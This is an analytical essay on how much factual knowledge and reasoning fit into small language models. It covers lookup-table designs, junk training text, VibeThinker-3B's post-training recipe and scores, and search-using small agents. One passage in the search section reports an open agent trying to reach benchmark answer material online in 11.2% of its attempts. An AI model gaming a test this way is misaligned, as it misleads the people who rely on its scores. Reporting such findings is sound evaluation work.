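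Pouransari and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced forgetting. In an ordinary network, every document changes all the parameters, so text on other subjects keeps overwriting a rare fact. A block at the third level changes only when the model trains on a document from that block's group. On average, that is one document in 4,096, and the documents in a group are about similar things. The model with blocks trained on twice as many tokens as the ordinary one, but that doesn't explain the improvement. Training the 410-million-parameter network on twice as much text without blocks raised its average score on knowledge-heavy tests by only 0.2 points, compared with 5 points with blocks.

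This method can also add knowledge to a finished model. The researchers froze Alibaba's 500-million-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and trained only a new bank of blocks on 1.1 trillion tokens. The model's accuracy on atomic numbers rose from 53% to 90%, but its average on tests of common knowledge fell by about two points.

These designs save compute by using far more storage. Apple's small network and its bank together hold 4.8 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the ordinary network they match. The twelvefold saving calculated above for ten billion facts is optimistic because it assumes that a parameter in a lookup table holds as many bits as one in a dense network. No one has measured the bits per parameter of these tables on clean data, but the comparisons with ordinary networks suggest that it would be much lower than in a dense network.

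Inactive parameters may help with more than facts. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model scored 23 points higher than its dense model on the word problems of GSM8K, with the same number of active parameters. However, Pouransari and colleagues cite work by Jelassi and others in which adding experts kept improving memorization while reasoning levelled off, as long as the active part stayed the same size.

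### Junk text and rare facts

The example assumed that every token states a useful fact. Allen-Zhu and Li tested what happens when most tokens don't. One eighth of their training tokens came from biographies of people the model was supposed to learn. The other seven eighths described people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, most of whom appeared once or never, so the model couldn't learn them. These tokens stood in for web text full of details such as the serial number of a random product.

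The junk text cut the model's capacity for the useful biographies by a factor of 20 when each biography appeared 100 times, even though the model stored almost none of the junk. Longer training recovered most of the lost capacity. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography also recovered most of it, reducing the loss to a factor of two. The researchers compare this token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the top of each Wikipedia passage. The model learned to prioritize the marked text without being told it was valuable.

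Junk increases compute by more than the loss of capacity alone would, because the model also has to process the junk. The last column below multiplies the two effects, assuming that a developer makes up for lost capacity by building a proportionally larger model. The baseline is 100 exposures on clean text.

| Useful facts appear | Other seven eighths of the text | Capacity loss | Compute for the same facts |
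|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | Random people | 20 times | 160 times |
| 300 times | Random people | 3 times | 72 times |
| 600 times | Random people | 1.5 times | 72 times |
| 1,000 times | Random people | 1.3 times | 104 times |
| 100 times | Random people, useful text labelled | 2 times | 16 times |
| 300 times | Random people, useful text labelled | None | 24 times |
| 100 times | The same 1,000 people over and over | None | 8 times |

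Storing the billion facts in the second column of the first example would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP on clean text and about 1.9 × 10^25 in the worst row of this table. Labelling the useful text would reduce the latter to about 1.9 × 10^24. The loss factors come from small models trained on useful text about up to a few hundred thousand people, so they might differ at a larger scale. Repetitive text, in the last row, does no harm beyond the time it takes to read. Random facts do the damage because the model can't learn them, but they keep changing its parameters.

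Uneven repetition also increases the compute needed. Suppose a billion facts follow the 1/r power law described earlier. If the rarest fact appears 100 times, the most common one appears 100 billion times. The text has to be about 21 times as long as one that repeats every fact 100 times, or 43 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Training a model that needs 10 billion parameters to store these facts would take about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

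Rewriting is a way round this. Allen-Zhu and Li had Meta's Llama 2 write 40 versions of each biography, and a model trained on these versions 25 times stored nearly as much knowledge as one that saw fresh wording every time. The slight loss came from irrelevant details that Llama 2 had added. Writing 40 versions of a billion facts with a model of 8 billion active parameters would take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the compute needed to train on them. A developer can therefore show a model 100 times a fact that appears only once on the web, but must first find a document that contains the fact and decide that it is worth teaching.

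### Which resource runs out first

The example can also show whether a real model has seen enough text to fill its storage. A model needs 200 tokens of training text per parameter to store 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact, and 4,000 tokens per parameter to store 2 bits after 1,000 exposures. Both figures assume that the text contains only facts, each repeated equally often.

| Model | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
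|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| Meta's largest lookup model | 138.7 billion | 1 trillion | 7 |
| DeepSeek's model with the larger table | 39.5 billion | 262 billion | 7 |

By this measure, only Qwen3-8B was trained on enough text to fill its capacity. The two models with about 400 billion parameters would be far from full even if their training text contained nothing but facts. The two lookup models were trained on the least text per parameter, which may explain much of their poor storage efficiency. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the model with the larger table was still improving relative to the others when training ended, and concluded that it had not yet used its full capacity.

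Recall keeps improving with size even if large models have room to spare, and a likely reason is that larger models learn a fact from fewer exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a study by Chang and colleagues in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts much more effectively than models with 1 billion. Meta's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter network also indicate that extra parameters can make up for some missing repetition. After 200 billion tokens of training, the network scored 50% on MMLU, a broad exam test, with an added table of 64 billion parameters, compared with 41% without it. After a trillion tokens, the table added only 3 points because the network without it had largely caught up.

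Storing facts takes compute mainly because dense networks use all their storage on every token. A better design would still need memory and repeated text, and for rare facts the repeated text is harder to get. With 10^24 FLOP and clean text that states each fact 100 times, a developer could train a dense model to store about 2.9 billion facts. A model with 3.8 billion active parameters and a lookup table could be trained on enough text to store about 22 billion, provided the table stored 1 bit per parameter, which nobody has shown. That model would need about 220 billion parameters and 44 trillion tokens of varied text with almost no junk, nearly three times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

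## How much reasoning fits in a small model

Bojie Li's fitted line for factual recall predicts a score of about 32% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 72% for one with a trillion. VibeThinker-3B, which the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo published in June 2026, has 3 billion parameters. It scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, while Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, scored 93.3%. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *VibeThinker-3B* that reasoning of this kind compresses into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs many.

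### How Sina Weibo trained the model

Sina Weibo's researchers built VibeThinker-3B by post-training Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a dense programming model that Alibaba had already pretrained. They kept its architecture, which Sebastian Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, calls the least surprising part of the project. Any difference between VibeThinker and its base model comes from post-training.

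The researchers first collected mathematics problems with reliable answers and programming problems with working tests, so that a program could mark the solutions. They made new problems from these by combining concepts or changing the constraints. Stronger teacher models solved each new problem several times, and the researchers treated the most common answer as correct.

The teachers also supplied complete worked solutions for distillation. The researchers kept several different solutions per problem so that the small model would learn more than one approach. They discarded wrong answers, code that failed its tests, and text that overlapped with the benchmarks. They trained the model on the whole collection five times, then twice more on a difficult subset. The subset contained only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that an earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, had failed in at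 least six of eight attempts.

Developers often keep the version of a model that answers best on a single attempt. Xu and colleagues instead picked versions by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, and merged the best version for each subject into one model. A model that solves a problem one time in five has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make the successful approach more common.

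In that stage, the model attempts a problem several times and a program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0. Training compares each reward with the group's average μ and its standard deviation σ:

A = (r − μ) / σ

If two of eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success gets A = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. The method then multiplies A by a weight that depends on p, the share of attempts that succeeded:

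w = exp(−γ × D), where D = p × ln(2p) + (1 − p) × ln(2 − 2p)

The weight is 1 when half the attempts succeed. If the constant γ is 1, the weight falls to 0.73 when either one or seven of eight attempts succeed. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model sometimes solves.

The researchers ran this stage on mathematics, then code, then science questions. During the mathematics stage, they shifted some reward from long correct solutions to short ones to encourage brevity. If one correct solution took 10,000 tokens and another took 20,000, the shorter one's reward became 1.2 and the longer one's became 0.8.

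A model that trains on one subject after another can lose some of what it learned earlier. To prevent this, the researchers collected correct solutions from the model after each subject and trained a single model on all of them, a step they call self-distillation. They favoured solutions to which this single model still assigned fairly low probability, because it had more to learn from them. A last round of reinforcement learning trained it to follow instructions about format and content.

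Raschka points out that the researchers did not test the recipe with each stage left out in turn. Their results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the teachers' solutions and how much from reinforcement learning.

### Scores beside much larger models

The table compares VibeThinker-3B with two other small models and two very large ones. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, and IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench and OJBench are sets of programming problems, scored by running the model's code. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. Google has not published the size of Gemini 3 Pro.

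| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 4 12B | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 63.3 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 48.7 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 62.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | 23.5 | not reported | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 |

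VibeThinker-3B compares best with the two large models on AIME 2026, where it leads Kimi K2.5 by one point. The contest has 30 problems, so that lead equals about a third of a problem, and all the leading models score near the top of the scale. VibeThinker-3B trails both large models on every other test in the table.

VibeThinker-3B's OJBench score fits poorly with the idea that reasoning compresses well into a small model. OJBench's hard programming problems have checkable answers and need little knowledge of the world, yet VibeThinker-3B scored 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro, almost the same gap as on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. With GPQA scores corrected for guessing among the four options, VibeThinker-3B gets about 68% of Gemini 3 Pro's score on GPQA and about 66% on OJBench.

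A comparison with slightly older models supports Xu and colleagues better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.9 on the hard programming problems in OJBench, level with VibeThinker-3B, and 86.4 on the science questions in GPQA. DeepSeek R1 0528, with 671 billion parameters, scored 33.6 on OJBench and 81.0 on GPQA. The 3-billion-parameter VibeThinker-3B scored 11 to 16 points lower on GPQA than these two models, though they did no better on OJBench.

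Xu and colleagues also tested their model on eight contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026 on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Each contest has four problems, and the model tried each problem four times, for a total of 128 submissions, of which 123 passed. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* describes these as 128 problems, but there were 32. Four of the five failures came from a single contest, in which seven of the 13 other models also passed 12 of 16 submissions. The model probably failed one hard problem in that contest on all four tries.

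GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128 submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111 and GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, passed 98. VibeThinker-3B ranked above Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, which reflects its specialization in such problems more than its general programming ability.

The reported scores are also higher when the model uses extra compute to answer. It solves each problem 32 times, extracts five key claims from each solution and tries to refute them. A solution's reliability is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power. A solution counts as 1 if all five claims survive, 0.33 if four do and 0.08 if three do. The final answer is the one whose solutions have the highest total reliability.

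This procedure raised the HMMT score from 89.3 to 95.4, the AIME 2026 score from 94.3 to 97.1, and the GPQA score by 2.7 points. Repeated attempts can correct reasoning errors, but they can't supply facts the model never stored.

### The Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain these results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, which divides a model's abilities into two kinds. Parameter-dense abilities, such as solving contest problems, depend on a few operations that a model reuses everywhere: searching for a solution, checking constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. These abilities fit into a compact "reasoning core". Parameter-expansive abilities depend on covering many separate facts, concepts and rare situations, so they need more parameters as the range of topics grows.

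This is the same division as between long addition and founding years. Xu and colleagues support it with benchmark scores and do not look inside the network. The experiment that edited low-curvature directions also supports the division for logic, but arithmetic behaved like the memorized facts.

The hypothesis doesn't specify the core's size, so we can't use it to predict how small a model can be before its reasoning fails. The two VibeThinker models offer a hint about that limit. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an earlier version of the same recipe.

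| Test | VibeThinker-1.5B | VibeThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 74.4 | 91.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 50.4 | 89.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 51.1 | 80.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.7 | 70.2 |

The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, did better on everything, and most of all on tournament mathematics. Some of the gain surely came from training, because the larger model had better data, longer reinforcement-learning contexts and a base trained on code instead of mathematics. Nobody has published results from training both sizes with the same recipe, so it is unknown how much of the gain, if any, came from size.

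GPQA is also a weak test of stored knowledge. VibeThinker-1.5B's base model scored 16.4 on it, below the 25 expected from guessing, and post-training raised that to 46.7. Post-training taught the model some science, but much of the gain probably came from better reasoning and from learning the expected answer format. Qwen3.5-4B has only a third more parameters than VibeThinker-3B but scored 76.2, six points higher, so VibeThinker-3B's score is not a hard limit for models of about its size. In Li's figures, GPQA scores at a fixed model size rose by about two points a month, while recall of plain facts hardly changed.

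Li's probes and the measurements of bits per parameter are much stronger evidence that knowledge needs many parameters than VibeThinker's GPQA score is. VibeThinker-3B is mainly evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, that demanding contest reasoning fits into 3 billion parameters.

### Other small models

Training matters at least as much as size among small models. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, the same as VibeThinker-3B, but scored 41.0 on AIME 2026, 53 points lower. Microsoft's Phi4-Reasoning-Plus has 14 billion parameters and scored 73.6, also below VibeThinker-3B. Qwen's 4-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 55.5 to 73.8 on HMMT and from 65.8 to 76.2 on GPQA between its July 2025 version and Qwen3.5, released in February 2026.

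The Decoder lists two more cases from 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B beat a predecessor 15 times its size on all the coding benchmarks, and the Abu Dhabi developers of Falcon H1R 7B claim that it matches models two to seven times larger.

A broader survey shows the same trend. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, downloaded scores for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard that averages six tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold within a year, close to the pace of the Densing Law. An average of 35% was a middling score, as the best on the leaderboard was 52%. Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to such tests.

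### Checking the scores

All of VibeThinker-3B's scores come from its developers. Raschka notes that the scores for other models come from their own reports and from public leaderboards, so the developers did not run every model under the same conditions. Such differences can affect scores. LiveCodeBench version 6, for example, has a set of 131 problems and a set of 454, and models usually score higher on the larger set. Xu and colleagues tested VibeThinker-1.5B on the smaller set and warned that some of the scores they compared it with may come from the larger one.

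Outside tests have been informal, with mixed results. On Hugging Face, one user, in *I tested this model*, had the model write linear algebra routines in Python from research papers and found it far worse than Qwen3.5-4B. The user suspected that the developers had trained it for benchmarks. The developers called the criticism fair and said their coding work focuses on contest problems and other tasks with checkable results. Another user, codingquark-personal, in *It's a very strong model for what it is trained! Bravo!*, gave it hard programming problems within its speciality and thought it performed exceptionally well. Both reports fit a model that is strong at a narrow kind of task.

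The other worry is contamination, where the model saw the test problems during training. Researchers disagree about whether Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had seen a popular set of mathematics problems before being tested on it. Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that leaked problems cannot explain VibeThinker-1.5B's results. Alibaba released VibeThinker's base model in September 2024, before the 2025 contests. That base model scored 4.3 on AIME 2025 and zero on LiveCodeBench.

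This argument rules out contamination in the base model but not in post-training, which came after those contests. Xu and colleagues removed training samples that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test. That filter catches copies but can miss reworded problems. If a teacher model had been trained on a contest problem and its solution, it could also have passed on the method in different words.

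The LeetCode contests are the best check for memorized answers, because the last one took place about two weeks before the developers published their report. Problems that recent can't have spread widely through training data, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for the model's coding scores. The 96% pass rate doesn't show that the model can handle unfamiliar kinds of problems, though, because programming contests reuse familiar techniques. The mathematics scores lack an equally recent check, since AIME 2026 took place months before the report.

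### What contest problems leave out

A contest problem includes everything the solver needs, has one correct answer and takes at most a few hours. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to tasks of this kind, which they call verifiable reasoning. They say that VibeThinker-3B does not match leading models in general ability.

The limit follows partly from the training method. Reinforcement learning needs a program that can separate good answers from bad ones, and such programs exist mainly for mathematics and code with tests. AIME scoring also counts only the final number, so a solution with a gap in its argument can earn full credit. Answers in much other work are harder to check. It may take weeks to find out whether a research plan was good, or whether someone chose the right bug to fix first.

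The user who tested VibeThinker-3B on research papers asked for code that can be run and checked, but the model first has to understand a long and possibly ambiguous text, which contest training hardly covers. Qwen3.5-4B did better at this, although it scores 18 points lower on LiveCodeBench. One informal comparison proves little, but it shows why a contest score can't be used as a measure of general reasoning.

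Working as an agent resembles solving contest problems even less. Raschka, citing the description published with VibeThinker-3B, reports that its developers did not train it to call tools or to program as an agent. Its contest scores are therefore not direct evidence of whether a model this size could pursue a goal over many steps. They do remove one reason for doubt, since a network that can keep a mathematical argument consistent over thousands of tokens evidently has the capacity for some long-range planning.

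### Small size and small compute

A compute cap counts FLOP, so a small model matters for a cap only if it also took little compute to train. For VibeThinker's own training, this is clearly true. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model than Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on 36 trillion tokens. If the older model saw as many, its pretraining took

6 × 3 × 10^9 × 3.6 × 10^13 = 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is about 1.7% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. The real figure is probably lower, because developers have tended to use more text for each new generation of models.

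Post-training adds little to this compute. Xu and colleagues report that post-training VibeThinker-1.5B took about 3,900 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, at a rental cost of $7,800. An H800 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the total is at most 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek used about 147,000 H800 chip-hours to post-train DeepSeek R1. The developers of VibeThinker-3B have not published its chip-hours.

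VibeThinker-1.5B's headline cost of $7,800 covers only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It leaves out Alibaba's pretraining and the teacher models that wrote its training solutions. Running the teachers takes relatively little compute. If they wrote a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each, using 100 billion active parameters, that took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training the teachers took far more.

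| Part of the work | Compute (FLOP) | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the 3-billion-parameter base | up to 6.5 × 10^23 | 36 trillion tokens, as for Qwen3-8B |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | up to 1.4 × 10^22 | Chip hours for VibeThinker-1.5B |
| Writing the teachers' solutions | about 2 × 10^21 | Assumed number of solutions and teacher size |
| Training one teacher | 1.3 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^25 | Trinity Large and Llama 3.1 405B as examples |

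Sina Weibo has not named the teachers, so the last row only shows a plausible range. If the teacher took as little compute to train as Trinity Large, the whole chain would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the compute of the small model alone. If it took as much as Llama 3.1 405B, the chain would take about 60 times the compute of the small model alone. But a teacher has to be trained only once and can then be used to train any number of small models. Under a cap that applies to each training run separately, only the first two rows would count for a model like VibeThinker-3B.

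The teachers matter because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. If the model fails every attempt at a problem, all the rewards equal the average, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Xu and colleagues dropped such problems from the training set before each stage. VibeThinker-1.5B's base model solved almost no hard contest problems, so reinforcement learning alone would have had few successes to build on. Training on the teachers' worked solutions got the model to sometimes solve problems it had never solved before, so reinforcement learning could then improve it further.

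Some evidence suggests that a large teacher is not always necessary. In *building a cognitive core 1*, Saponati pretrained 800-million-parameter models on mathematical text and on versions of it rewritten by another model of the same size. The rewrites spelled out the thinking behind each step, turned documents into study notes, or rephrased them for a small learner. All three kinds improved accuracy. On GSM8K, models trained on rewritten text needed only a third to a sixth as many tokens to match the final score of the model trained on the original. On the harder MATH500, they needed about 40% as many.

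Writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training a model of the same size on it, so rewriting still saves compute. Saponati also checked whether the models had only learned to put answers in the expected format. In most of the improved cases, the model trained on the original text had not found the right answer in any format.

This experiment still relies partly on large models. The rewriting model was a finished Qwen model, and Saponati leaves open how much of the gain is really distillation. GSM8K problems are also far easier than AIME problems. Saponati has shown that small models can improve the training text of other small models, but not that they could reach VibeThinker's level this way.

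So a strong existing teacher lowers the compute others need to reach a given level of contest reasoning. Developers can already download large open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 to use as teachers. A limit on future training runs would not take these models away.

### Could broad abstractions need a large network?

Goedecke doubts that a small model can reason as well as a large one, because techniques may depend on concrete examples and on abstractions that only a large network can hold. He wrote before either VibeThinker model appeared. His essay also includes some evidence against a simple link between size and ability. GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, scored around 44% on the MMLU exam, while a Google Gemma model with 3 billion scored about 65%. He estimates that a well-built model of half the size keeps 90% of the ability.

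At least for contest mathematics, VibeThinker-3B fits whatever abstractions a solver needs into 3 billion parameters, along with its knowledge of language and code. This weakens the argument that strong reasoning needs a large network in every domain.

The part about examples remains untested, because VibeThinker-3B isn't a cognitive core in Karpathy's sense. Alibaba pretrained its base on a large amount of ordinary text and code, and the teachers then supplied many worked examples. Sina Weibo didn't remove any knowledge from the model. VibeThinker-3B shows that a small network can learn a technique from many examples and keep it, but not that the technique would survive in a network that had discarded the examples or never seen them. Testing that would take two models of the same size with the same post-training, one of them pretrained on text with most facts removed.

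Goedecke also thinks that large models stay coherent for longer when they work as agents. Broad abstractions could be one reason, since agent work may depend on them more than contests do. Contest problems come from a few well-studied fields, such as number theory and combinatorics, and a model can practise each type many times. An unfamiliar software project or a scientific question can combine concepts that never appeared together in training. If large networks are better at connecting distant ideas, they should have an advantage on such tasks, and the 20-point gap on OJBench may be an early sign of it. But more practice on hard programming problems might close that gap, as practice did for AIME.

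His last reason for scepticism is low demand for small models. They were already stronger than GPT-3.5 when he wrote, but he considered them mostly toys because people prefer the better answers of the latest large models. This preference may well explain why companies keep building large models, but it doesn't affect what a small model can do for someone who has no access to a larger one or wants to avoid using a company's service.

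## Search and documents as a substitute for stored facts

Contest problems include every fact the solver needs, but most other work does not. Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core and the argument that a compute cap doesn't affect how a model acts both depend on a small model being able to look up whatever it hasn't stored. To look something up, the model writes a query, and a program sends it to a search engine and adds the results to the text the model can read.

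### Four billion parameters and a search engine

*Jan-nano Technical Report* (Dao and Vu, 2025) describes a model built for looking things up. Its developers started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and trained it on 10,325 questions that each require two to four linked facts. A local program imitated a search engine by returning up to ten documents with 150-character previews, and the model could open any of them in full. Reinforcement learning at first rewarded correct use of these tools, and later mainly rewarded correct answers.

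Dao and Vu tested the result on SimpleQA's short factual questions, this time with real Google searches.

| Model | Parameters | Search | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | not published | no | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | no | 52.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | not published | no | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | yes | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek | 671 billion | yes | 78.2% |
| Jan-nano | 4 billion | yes | 80.7% |
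| Jan-nano, longer context | 4 billion | yes | 83.2% |

With search, the better Jan-nano beat the best closed-book model by 21 points. It also beat a DeepSeek model 168 times its size that could search too, though Dao and Vu warn that the two used different search tools. The table has no closed-book score for Qwen3-4B, so it doesn't show how much search added. Training added up to 24 points, the gap between Jan-nano and Qwen3-4B, which is the same size and could also search. Some 10,000 training questions can't have taught Jan-nano many of SimpleQA's facts, so most of that gain must be skill at searching.

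### What a search still takes from memory

If someone asks when the Museu da Misericórdia was founded, Llama 3.1 8B and similar models almost never answer the question from memory.

To decide when to search, a model has to notice that it doesn't know something, and small models are bad at this. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, found that Qwen3-1.7B knew less than Qwen3-32B but searched less often, and often made up an answer instead. They then trained the small model only on examples in which the large model had looked up every fact, discarding those with phrases such as "I remember". The small model's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine two facts, rose to 57.6, compared with 47.9 after ordinary distillation and 60.3 for the large model. When the small model was allowed to skip the search on just the 5% of queries where it was most confident, it lost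 5 to 9 points, while the large model lost 0.3. So a developer can train a small model to search every time instead of relying on it to recognize what it doesn't know, but it will run more searches.

Writing a search query takes background knowledge. The model must recognize a Portuguese name and should know that more than one town has a museum with that name. Extra searches don't make up for poor queries. According to *SAGE* (2026), a comparison of research agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash searched nearly twice as often as GPT-5 on short questions and still scored far lower, because stronger models split questions up better and chose better evidence. But a larger model doesn't always write better queries. When Dao and Vu let two models reason before searching, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% on a tenth of SimpleQA and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.0%. The larger model had added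 date filters that removed the right pages.

A search may return one museum in Porto and another in Salvador, Brazil, and the model has to choose. Larger models seem to be better at this. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them five retrieved passages per question. The passages raised the probability of the correct answer most in the smallest models, but they raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in the larger ones. A likely explanation is that the passages also made wrong options more plausible, and small models were worse at telling them from the right one.

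A model needs vocabulary and some grasp of the subject to understand what it reads. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B the evidence that the 32-billion-parameter model had found, and reported that accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7%. This comparison overstates the gain, because the higher score covers only questions that the large model had answered correctly, while the lower one appears to cover an unselected set. Even with sufficient evidence, the small model failed on a quarter of the questions. Dao and Vu saw the same failure in Jan-nano, which sometimes opened the right document but drew the wrong conclusion, or stopped reading as soon as it found something familiar.

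Some search agents use another model to read web pages. In the system described in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reads each page and passes an answer to the agent. The score of such an agent therefore depends partly on how well the other model reads.

Combining search results is the hardest step for small models. On BrowseComp-Plus, where each question needs many linked searches, Liu and colleagues' trained model scored 10.0, compared with 21.0 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Always searching had closed most of the gap on two-fact questions, but it closed little of the gap on BrowseComp-Plus.

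### Harder searches

BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. *Jais 3* (2026) explains that BrowseComp-Plus uses 830 of them with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that every model searches the same text.

Small models have improved quickly on BrowseComp. In October 2025, *Beyond Turn Limits* reported 33.5% for a search-trained model with 32 billion parameters, a higher score than DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion. A year later, *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reported 49.0% with 4 billion parameters and 61.6% with 9 billion.

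To create training questions, Pang and colleagues had a program pick an obscure record, such as an issue of a journal, and describe it with several clues that each fit many records but together fit only one. They trained the models first on successful searches and then with reinforcement learning. Long searches overflow a model's context, so the model periodically summarizes what it has found and continues from the summary.

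| Model | Parameters | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the base of the 9B agent | 9 billion | 18.3 | 17.0 |
| Glasseeker-4B | 4 billion | 49.0 | 21.2 |
| Glasseeker-9B | 9 billion | 61.6 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 52.0 | 29.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 66.0 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 83.4 | 48.1 |

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro all score higher than the 9B agent on BrowseComp, so the paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that the agent outperforms leading proprietary agents on almost all the benchmarks. Kimi K3, a newer model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is further ahead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists its score as 91.2, but lists only 44.4 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and scores below the 4B agent.

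The software around the model strongly affects these scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's developer reported a score of 83.4, but the model scored 61.4 in an outside test that did not summarize or clear old results. Agents may also find the benchmark's answers online. Pang and colleagues found that one open agent tried to reach benchmark material in 11.2% of its attempts, and its score fell from 63.4 to 58.3 when they blocked those pages.

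The LiveBrowseComp column is the fairer comparison between small and large models, because Pang and colleagues ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and their own agents with the same software. On that benchmark, the 9B agent trails DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 17 points and GLM-5.2 by 10. On BrowseComp, where they also ran GLM-5.2 with that software, the 9B agent trails it by 4 points.

### Using the web to check a guess

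*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) studied whether agents find answers on the web or only confirm what they already remember. With all tools removed, large models still solved 20% to 45% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of questions closed-book, while small open models built on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 1.5%.

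With search switched on, more than half of the large models' queries contained information that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in search results. For example, a model might guess which school the clues describe, then search for it. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the models used it less than a third of the time.

In another test, the researchers left search on but removed every document that supported the correct answer. The average score of six large models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. Wrong but plausible documents evidently led the models away from answers they would otherwise have given. Some of the drop may be sensible caution, since a model that declines to answer because it finds no support also scores zero.

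The 335 questions in LiveBrowseComp each depend on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the researchers wrote them, so no model could have stored it. Without search, models scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than they did on BrowseComp, although people found the two sets equally hard, solving 30% of one and 31% of the other.

The 9B agent fell further behind GLM-5.2 on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. If large models led on BrowseComp only because they remembered answers, the gap should have narrowed. The scores don't show which of several other explanations is right. Large models may know more about how the world is organized, such as which agencies publish which reports, and so make better guesses about where to look. They may also be better at searching, or the 9B agent's training may have suited BrowseComp's style of question.

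### Leaving the facts out of training

Jan-nano and the Glasseek agents began as ordinary models that already stored facts in their parameters. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) at Cornell University tried to keep the facts out from the start. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, they used a model to mark the facts in three billion tokens of Wikipedia text and collected them in a database of 54.6 million entries such as (Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769). They inserted a database lookup into the text at each marked place. Training did not penalize the network for failing to predict the value that the lookup returned. It therefore pushed the network to learn when to look something up and what to ask for, but did not directly push it to memorize the answer.

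They tested the models by having them write short biographies and counting the share of claims that a reference source supported.

| Model | Parameters | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, same text | 382 million | 14.0% |
| Model with database | 382 million | 31.9% |
| Same model, database switched off | 382 million | 12.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 40.3% |

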